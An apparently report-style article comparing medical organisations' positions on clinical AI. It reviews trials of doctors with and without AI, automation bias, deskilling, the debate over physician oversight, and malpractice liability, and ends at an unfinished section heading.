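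Much of the BMA's strongest language is about patients' data. The BMA's *ARM 2025* (2025) records that its annual meeting in June 2025 called the US company Palantir "an unacceptable choice of partner" for the NHS's new data platform. In May 2026 David Strain, who chairs the BMA's Board of Science, warned that the question was now who would control the data, not whether the NHS would use AI, according to CARE's *BMA warn about risk to NHS data from AI* (2026). Delegates debated AI again in June 2026, according to the BMA's *Highlights from ARM 2026* (2026), so some of its 2025 positions may have changed.

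The BMA is much harder on people who take over doctors' tasks. The September 2025 meeting said that any expansion of advanced practitioners, such as nurses with extra training, must come with "explicit non-substitution for doctors in diagnosis, prescribing, and clinical decision-making", and told the BMA to ballot members for industrial action if employers impose unsafe arrangements. The BMA's *Preventing doctor substitution* campaign is also about non-doctor roles. In a June 2026 press release, Emma Runswick, deputy chair of the BMA's council, accused NHS managers of a "potentially disastrous abdication of safety responsibilities" over advanced practitioners on medical rotas (BMA, 2026).

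The more likely explanation is that practitioners already fill places on rotas and software does not, though the BMA may just fear software less. If a hospital began to cover a night shift with AI and one fewer doctor, the BMA could apply the same demands to AI almost word for word.

### The British college and regulator

The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) trains and examines many of the same GPs whom the BMA represents as a union. The RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) acknowledges that AI could reduce paperwork and improve access to care, but raises concerns about liability, regulation, accuracy and environmental impact. The RCGP (2026) also sent evidence to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

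The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, found in its latest workplace report that they increasingly use technology to work more efficiently and make time for patients, according to Healthcare Today's *AI is helping doctors* (2026).

Local medical committees, which represent GPs in their areas, insist more strongly on the doctor's role. Pulse's *LMCs call for ‘appropriate controls’ on AI in general practice* reports that their conference voted that AI will not remove the need for doctors' oversight. Representatives also held that only a fully trained and experienced doctor can effectively challenge questionable output. A trial could test this claim by asking GPs, nurses and pharmacists to find errors planted in an AI's advice. The conference added that AI could make care safer only when doctors are "enabled and indemnified to challenge it" (indemnity means that somebody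 else pays if a patient sues).

### Europe, Australia, Canada and the world federation

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) represents national medical associations, including the German Medical Association, in Brussels. Its *Policy on deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024) welcomes the European Union's study of how to bring AI into healthcare and calls for governments to encourage insurance for AI and cyber risks. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national associations, holds that AI should augment doctors, who remain "ultimately responsible for patient care", according to a WMA summary of its webinars. The WMA also wants doctors involved in designing and validating the tools.

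The Australian Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) permits AI use only with "appropriate ethics oversight". In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners sees "great potential" in AI but wants GPs involved in its development and regulators to monitor products after release. Doctors of BC, the medical association for the Canadian province of British Columbia, consulted its members and promised to seek funding and training for those who want to adopt AI.

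| Body | Supports | Conditions and objections | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP (US specialty society) | AI that augments doctors' decisions | Doctors keep their skills; local oversight matched to risk | Published ethical guidance |
| AAFP (US specialty society) | Faster adoption, especially in small practices | National registry; shared liability | Lobbied the health department; set up a network with developers |
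| FSMB (US licensing boards) | AI as a tool for doctors | Doctor accountable; opposes over-regulation by boards | Set up a workgroup on unsupervised AI |
| BMA (UK association and union) | Responsible use in the NHS | Opposes funding tied to AI; government liable for imposed autonomous AI | Resolved to back members who refuse untested software |
| RCGP (UK college) | Less paperwork, better access | Concerns about liability, accuracy and regulation | Gave evidence to a national commission |
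| CPME (European associations) | EU work on deploying AI | Insurance for AI and cyber risks | Issued policy recommendations |
| World Medical Association | AI that augments doctors | Doctors stay responsible and help to design tools | Ran webinars for doctors |
| RACGP (Australian college) | AI in general practice | GPs help to develop it; monitoring after release | Promised to help GPs learn to use it |

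### Who should answer for mistakes

These bodies readily agree that doctors should help design AI, because this gives doctors influence and requires little of them. They disagree more about who is responsible for errors. The FSMB holds the doctor accountable, the AAFP wants developers to share liability, and the BMA wants the government to bear liability for autonomous software that the government imposes.

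These positions are partly compatible, because professional discipline and compensation are separate matters. If a doctor signs an AI-written prescription without reading it, a board could suspend her and a court could still make the developer pay part of the damages. The positions conflict over errors that a careful doctor could not have caught. The FSMB's phrase "any harms that occur" would cover them, but the AAFP rejects liability for system failures that a practice can't control.

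The bodies divide roughly by role, with those that represent doctors wanting to share the blame and the one that represents regulators leaving it with the doctor. The World Medical Association fits this pattern less well, because it represents doctors but still calls them ultimately responsible. However, being responsible for a patient's care does not necessarily mean paying for a programming error.

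### Whether unions and colleges differ

The BMA and the RCGP offer the best comparison because they work in the same health service and both speak for GPs. Both see benefits in AI and worry about liability. Their methods differ more, as one would expect from their different powers. The RCGP put its case to a regulatory commission, while the BMA backed individual doctors in possible disputes with employers.

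The BMA also has more reason to worry that an employer or the government will impose software on doctors. American family doctors who own their practices can often decline to buy a product, although the AAFP complains that large hospitals too often leave frontline doctors out of such decisions. Doctors who can't refuse a tool have an interest in making someone else responsible for it, whether or not they belong to a union.

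### Salaries and fees

How doctors are paid might also shape their position. Under fee-for-service, an insurer or government pays for each visit or procedure, so a program that handles a visit by itself can take a fee away from a doctor. NHS hospitals pay their doctors salaries, and English GP practices receive much of their funding based on how many patients they have registered. The same program would save these doctors work without immediately reducing their pay. If income drove resistance, there should be more of it where doctors are paid by fee.

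The positions look almost the reverse of what the income theory predicts. The BMA makes some of the toughest demands, while the AAFP and the Australian college, many of whose members earn fees for consultations, are friendlier to AI. But this is weak evidence against the theory, because the BMA is a union facing a powerful government, and most of the tools the other two bodies welcome are assistive and don't threaten doctors' fees. Only their response to autonomous AI would test the theory fairly.

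The AAFP argues that fee-for-service payment will lead developers to build tools that increase the volume of services instead of improving care. It wants insurers to move to value-based payment, which rewards better results and lower costs. A practice paid this way could let software handle routine blood-pressure checks and keep some of the savings, so its doctors would have less to lose from autonomous AI. The reform might also bring primary care more money, which the AAFP has wanted for other reasons. Still, the AAFP's support for a payment system that makes visits less valuable suggests that its main aim is not to ensure that doctors handle every visit.

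### Nurses' unions

American nurses' unions have protested publicly against AI. In April 2024, for example, members of the California Nurses Association demonstrated outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. Nurses have less control over such software than most doctors, who can usually ignore a suggested diagnosis they disagree with. A hospital can use a program that scores how sick its patients are to decide how many nurses a ward needs, which can change nurses' workload and threaten jobs. A nurse who thinks the score is too low still has to work the shift with too few colleagues.

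Some unions and doctors have also jointly opposed autonomous AI. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the FSMB about software that Utah was piloting to renew prescriptions. The signatories included AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, and Physicians for a National Health Program. They asked the FSMB to press state boards to oppose such systems until their safety and legality had been reviewed further. They wanted a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances, and boards to require records of when clinicians override the software. They warned that administrators seeking speed and lower labour costs could otherwise reduce supervision to a formality.

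The charge of protectionism doesn't fit this coalition well. A doctors' group and a health workers' union might have jobs or income to defend, but the National Health Law Program and the National Health Care for the Homeless Council, which advocate for patients who struggle to get care, also signed. Those patients might gain the most from quick, cheap renewals, but they would also have the fewest other chances to catch a mistake.

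## The argument that a physician must oversee AI

Almost every medical body with a position on clinical AI wants a doctor to oversee it, and so do doctors. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, in which 99% of respondents said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions on its own.

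### What oversight can mean

Physician oversight can involve very different amounts of work. Suppose software adjusts the drug doses of patients with high blood pressure. A doctor could approve each change before it reaches the patient, check perhaps one in twenty changes afterwards, or be on call and step in only when the software raises an alert or a patient complains. A human "in the loop" usually means somebody who approves each case, and some writers use "on the loop" for the looser arrangements.

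Only approval in advance can stop a single wrong dose. Reviewing a sample of charts is better for finding patterns that no single chart would reveal, such as doses that are consistently too low for older patients. On-call cover depends on somebody noticing a problem, so it is weakest against errors that cause no symptoms for months. Medical bodies rarely specify which form of oversight they want, and the AMA's June 2026 policy leaves the choice open.

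### The argument and a condition it needs

The case for approving every decision rests on three premises:

1. AI makes errors that a doctor would catch.
2. Doctors do catch them in practice.
3. The gain exceeds the cost in delay and access to care.

If all three are true, a doctor should stay in the loop. But the second premise needs a further condition, because a doctor who can overrule a wrong answer can also overrule a right one. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review improves accuracy only if

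(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *s*.

If the software is right 60% of the time, a doctor who reviews its answers improves accuracy only if she is more than one and a half times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely. A doctor who improves the results of weak software can therefore, with the same habits, worsen those of strong software. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, so it favours the software slightly too much if doctors are especially good at catching the dangerous ones.

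### Doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone

The 2024 trial that set off the current argument is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, a model several generations old. Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors access to GPT-4 on top of their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the field, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

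*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the doctors just hadn't known how to use the AI. It used the same cases and a customised GPT-4, which made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and set out where the two disagreed. Seventy US doctors took part. They scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group using it. Working with the customised AI closed most of the gap, but the doctors did not measurably improve on what it could do alone. The AI's own score comes from only 30 responses, so the trial could have missed a difference of a few points in either direction.

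The customised GPT-4 was also less independent than intended. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had that answer, compared with 3% where it did not. Doctors who want an independent second opinion should probably wait to share their own diagnoses until the AI has given its answer.

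In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a program that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the counts in the paper imply that the program was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its answers.

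| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) |

The same counts can be used to test the first two premises. The program was wrong 92 times, and in 48 of those cases the doctor had already chosen the right answer. So doctors could have caught about half of its errors, which supports the first premise. But they kept their right answer in only 31 of those 48 cases, and so corrected 34% of the program's wrong answers. They also ended up wrong in 67 (10%) of the 644 cases where the program was right. They were therefore about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but because the program was right seven times as often as it was wrong, they needed to be seven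 times as likely to break even.

A clinician and software together can be more accurate than either alone. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports accuracy of 96.8% for senior clinicians, 97% for the software and 98.1% for the two combined.

The researchers averaged the clinician's confidence with the software's probability, so neither could overrule the other. Averaging works best when both are about equally good and err on different cases.

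In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure. Giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. He proposes dividing the work instead, so that the AI reads the scans on which its confidence is high and radiologists read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure.

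Most of these trials used written cases or stored images. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) likens such tests to licensing examinations, which isolate complex reasoning and leave out much of medical practice. A study in *Science* was somewhat closer to clinical practice because it used real emergency department data. Meyer (2026) reports in *AI Outperforms ER Doctors in Diagnostic Cases, Study Points to Collaborative Care* that OpenAI's o1-preview matched or outperformed doctors at diagnosis, triage and choosing the next step. The researchers called for faster and more rigorous evaluation, and did not conclude that AI was ready to replace doctors.

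### When the advice is wrong

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that with wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

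These alarming numbers don't measure what happens in a hospital. The "AI" was a set of prepared suggestions, it erred far more often than real products do, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The high error rate could even have made the readers more suspicious than they would be at work. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has described a doctor who trusts an AI because it was right the last 20 times (Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care*, 2026). Software that is right 99% of the time will get through 20 cases without an error about four times in five, and doctors get less practice at catching its errors as it improves.

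An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Neither training nor citations reliably protect doctors from AI errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. The AMA wants developers to supply citations, but these can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors were right and the program was wrong, the doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no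 citation seemed to support the program's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

Other studies found much less harm. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations. This is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it shows that such harm was rare in the trial but is little evidence of how well pathologists resist wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where a statistical comparison found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The doctors may have formed their own judgments or ignored the chatbot.

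The same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from AI. The problem seems to be taking advice under uncertainty, whoever gives it. Together, the experiments show that doctors catch some errors but miss many, especially when the wrong answer looks well supported.

### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

A physician who reviews an AI's work has to be able to do the task herself. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only procedures performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

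If the software caused that fall, doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the study was not randomised, and Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients, or the season, could account for some or all of the fall. The study also does not show whether the endoscopists had lost a skill or had stopped looking as hard, and reduced effort would be easier to correct. This study is the only direct evidence of deskilling that Sánchez's search found.

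Patients may still be better off overall while the software is running. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to.

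His example is less reassuring about oversight than about surgery. Surgeons could let an old skill go because better tools made it unnecessary, but a doctor needs the old skill for as long as she checks an AI's work. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA asks the profession to preserve the "independent clinical expertise" that oversight requires. Regular practice without AI might preserve it, but the patients whom doctors practise on could get worse care.

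### The *JAMA* article

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an opinion article that rejects the second premise. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argued that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

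Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies in which AI outperformed physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of them did so in 15.9%. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 hard cases about four times as accurately as doctors did, but the comparison is unfair because the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they would in practice.

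The more contentious claim is that having a doctor oversee AI may make care worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but that when the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame deskilling and "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to overrule software even after learning that it is more accurate. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, though this does not show that the teams did worse. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference either, so the evidence that doctors add little to strong software is better than the evidence that they do harm.

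The article also compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams. But unlike a chess program, which has the complete position, a diagnostic program may lack relevant information because it receives only what someone has reported or measured.

Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence is simulated, that doctors still match or beat AI in a few studies, including some of atypical cases, and that language models can behave unpredictably. They conclude, in a passage epocrates quotes, that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable". Some of them stand to profit. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with health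 care holdings. Those interests are a reason to check their sources, but they don't make the cited trials wrong, and doctors have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

### John Whyte's reply

In reply to this article, John Whyte of the AMA told Owens that a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. He is probably right about how the term is used, since nobody would say that a glucose meter practises medicine. But the article covers five tasks, and some of them, such as choosing drugs or managing diabetes for years, are medical practice by any ordinary definition. The article also disputes that patients do better when a doctor reviews the software's work, and a definition of medical practice cannot settle that question.

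Whyte had better arguments, which concerned the evidence. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wired*'s coverage, reports his objections that some of the studies cited in the JAMA article were only simulations, that some contradicted the article's conclusions, and that most patients in a recent study struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots. The JAMA article acknowledges that some of the studies were simulations.

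He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and depends on judgment and intuition. If he means that intuition leads to better decisions, trials can test that, and the results so far give the claim little support. If he means that patients value a human doctor, he may well be right, but that is a reason to offer them one rather than to require a doctor to approve the software's decisions.

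According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of treatment and take responsibility for the outcome. Rodman had worked on the trial by Everett and colleagues, so he knew the evidence well. Their argument is strongest where the right treatment depends on what the patient wants, as with chemotherapy that might add two months of life but cause a good deal of sickness. It is weaker for a urinary infection with one standard treatment.

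### What the software is never told

Written cases already contain the patient's history and examination findings, but in practice somebody has to obtain them. Errors that begin at that step are the best evidence for the first premise. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) quotes a doctor named Schwamm as saying that AI has "no way to extract that information itself".

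In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) gives the example of a patient she saw during her training who had abdominal pain and constipation. Chida suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions she had, but he noticed that the patient was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just learned she had advanced colon cancer. The likely diagnosis stayed the same, but the conversation turned to the patient's fears and future screening.

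The study that Whyte cited, by an Oxford team in *Nature Medicine*, tested how chatbots perform when members of the public use them. The chatbots diagnosed much less accurately than when researchers gave them the written cases directly. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant shortened "the worst headache of my life", a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, to a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be less likely to do. The criticism is fair, although real patients also leave things out.

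Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who could see what the AI had recommended. This is some of the best evidence on their side because the patients were real. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were virtual and mostly about simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the AI gave no recommendation in about a fifth of cases. Results on harder cases are worse. In a simulation described in adigaskell's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, AI completed 22% of the recommended dialogue with patients, compared with 62% for students.

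Missing information is a good argument for having somebody examine the patient, but not for having a doctor approve the software's conclusions from a screen, because she is missing the same information. If nobody has felt the patient's abdomen, she doesn't know what that examination would have shown. A nurse who examines the patient before the software runs might prevent more errors than a doctor who reads its output afterwards.

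### What a doctor's approval costs

Careful review uses up the time that AI could save. A doctor who approves sixty cases an hour saves time but is unlikely to catch many errors. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case with the AI, or five to six cases an hour. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer over them.

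Waiting can also harm patients. In a 2023 trial that the *JAMA* article cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it under standard care. Patients who wait for a doctor may still be misdiagnosed. One estimate that Sánchez cites puts outpatient diagnostic errors at about 5%, or 12 million American adults a year.

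Physician oversight of AI works better where checking is quick. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis of an obscure illness means working through the case again. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

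The third premise therefore holds only for some uses. Having a doctor approve each case makes most sense when an error could be grave and irreversible, a doctor is already present, and she can check the output quickly. It makes least sense for routine, reversible decisions about patients who would otherwise wait weeks. A doctor could review a sample of those decisions instead.

Reviewing a sample of cases can also reveal failures that approving each case does not. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside Epic, its developer, had evaluated it. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time and could accept or dismiss each one. The failures became clear only when researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays together and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its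 alerts were false.

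## Who is liable when AI contributes to harm

A doctor who reviews an AI's output may have to pay damages if that output is wrong. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove negligence: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances, and both sides usually call other doctors as expert witnesses to testify about it. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, because patients can die even when their doctors are competent.

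The patient can also sue the hospital or the software's maker. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence and can be sued directly if they fail to vet AI tools. Makers are liable for defective products under product liability law, sometimes even if they were careful. But doctors "bear the biggest risk", according to Srivastava, quoted in Medical Economics (2025).

### One patient, two lawsuits

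Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, two days after a long flight. She may have a blood clot in her lung, which a scan would show. The hospital's software rates her risk as low and advises against a scan. The doctor agrees and sends her home, where she dies of a clot. Her family's lawyer argues that the patient's calf was swollen, that any competent doctor would have ordered the scan, and that this doctor relied on the software instead of her own judgment.

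Now suppose the software rates her risk as high and advises a scan. The doctor blames a chest infection and sends her home, and she dies. This time the lawyer shows the jury the warning and when the doctor dismissed it.

Doctors describe this as a double bind, and an AMA briefing on state policy mentions possible liability both for using AI and for not using it. But in both lawsuits the court must decide whether a competent doctor with the same information would have ordered the scan. If the patient's calf was swollen, the doctor was probably negligent in both cases. If nothing else pointed to a clot, she has a good defence for following the AI's advice but a weaker one for overruling it, because the warning was part of the information she had.

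In *JAMA* in 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. They expected the doctor to be liable in only two: when she rejects correct advice to give standard care, and when she follows wrong advice to depart from it. On this analysis, a doctor who always gives standard care is safe from liability, but her patients lose out whenever the software correctly recommends something else. Her safety also depends on what her colleagues do, because scanning every patient the software flags becomes standard care once most emergency doctors do it.

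Patients rarely sue a doctor for ordering a scan that software correctly classified as unnecessary, because the scan brings a bill and some radiation but seldom an injury serious enough to justify a lawsuit. Fear of liability therefore encourages doctors to follow the software when it flags a problem but disregard it when it finds none, which reduces the savings that accurate software could bring.

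### What mock jurors decide

In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment that tested these fears. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a case in which a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants were no more lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care than towards those who accepted it. Standard care may therefore protect a doctor less in front of a jury than the analysis by Price and his co-authors implies.

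In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when the AI had found it. In the lung-cancer case, the figures were 65%, 64% and 79%.

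In this experiment, nearly all of the radiologist's extra legal risk came from overruling correct AI advice, while making the same mistake as the AI made little difference. Fewer participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when they also learned how often the software raised false alarms. That information matters for fairness. For example, most of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed every one would usually have been right, but a jury would hear only about a patient who had sepsis.

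Unlike jurors in a trial, participants in both experiments heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. In the second study, only about 130 people read each version. Most malpractice claims end without a verdict, but lawyers settle them according to what they expect a jury to do, so these attitudes can still affect the outcome.

### Few real cases

Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for AI policy and research, describes the case law on physical injury from AI or other software as sparse. Its researchers analysed 51 such cases, which concerned defective software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software in deciding on care, or faulty software inside medical devices. The count overstates the experience with AI because it includes conventional software. It also leaves out disputes that the parties settled before a court wrote about them.

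A contract can decide who pays. In Alabama, a family sued over the death of a patient who had been through a screening program for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A former state-appointed medical examiner in Texas objects to such terms on KevinMD (2026), a website where doctors publish opinion pieces. He argues that a real review needs the records, the time to compare them and the authority to reach a different decision. A doctor who is given a finished note to sign may have none of these, even though she has agreed in writing that the judgment was hers.

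Hospitals and large practices can bargain over these terms. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* tells them to use the "buyer's market" to demand that the developer carry adequate insurance, drop its disclaimers and indemnify them. AI vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. A doctor in a small practice who accepts standard terms on a website has little chance of changing them.

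### How much doctors care about liability

In its 2026 survey, the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of the 1,419 doctors who answered put them first. Random ranking would have given each action an average rank of 4.0 and about 14% of first places. Monitoring after release came second at 3.4, followed by stronger oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA at 3.6. Telling patients about the use of AI came last at 4.8.

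Liability was therefore the leading concern, though not by a wide margin, and more than two-thirds of doctors put something else first. The AMA also asked about clear rules, which could still hold doctors liable in every case. The ranking supports the AMA's claim that doctors care who is responsible, but it doesn't show how many want protection from lawsuits.

It is also unclear how much liability slows adoption. In its 2025 advice on the federal AI action plan, the AMA said liability was a top issue for doctors and was holding back their use of AI. Yet when TechNation asked the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld whether unsettled policy was keeping doctors from adopting AI, he said it was too early to tell. Since then, doctors' use of AI has risen quickly under much the same liability law. The effect may be larger for particular tools, since worries about liability led some British GPs to stop using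 AI scribes.

### The AMA's proposals since 2019

In 2019 AMA delegates adopted the principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints the text. Under the policy, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance. A company that uses a non-disclosure agreement to hide flaws or injuries is liable for any harm. The AMA also said that doctors should not be penalized for declining to use AI while the evidence and the standard of care are unsettled.

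Under the policy, anyone who mandates a tool must bear "all applicable liability", but only where the mandate "prevents mitigation of risk and harm". Nashville Medical News left out that condition when it reported the policy. The condition matters because a hospital that requires doctors to consult a tool but lets them overrule it could argue that its mandate didn't prevent them from mitigating risk and harm.

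The AMA's 2023 principles called for limits on doctors' liability, but also for that liability to follow "current legal approaches to medical liability", Medical Economics reported. Its later policy says that doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. Ehrenfeld argued that the developer, the vendor or the buyer is often better placed than the doctor to prevent the harm, so placing all the liability on the user "seems misguided".

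The AMA framework that Muoio covered, published on 29 October 2026, divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework's position is that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. A vendor can use such a clause to make its customer pay for claims about the vendor's own software.

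Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others that require a particular product would be responsible if using it led to harmful errors. Patients would bring claims against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice.

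The November proposal goes well beyond the AMA's 2019 policy, which asked developers to accept liability for autonomous systems. As Bettelheim describes it, the proposal covers AI products in general, most of which are assistive, so a doctor has a chance to catch their errors. The AMA's example is software that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to verify which data the software used, but she can often look up the results herself.

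### Who would pay the patient?

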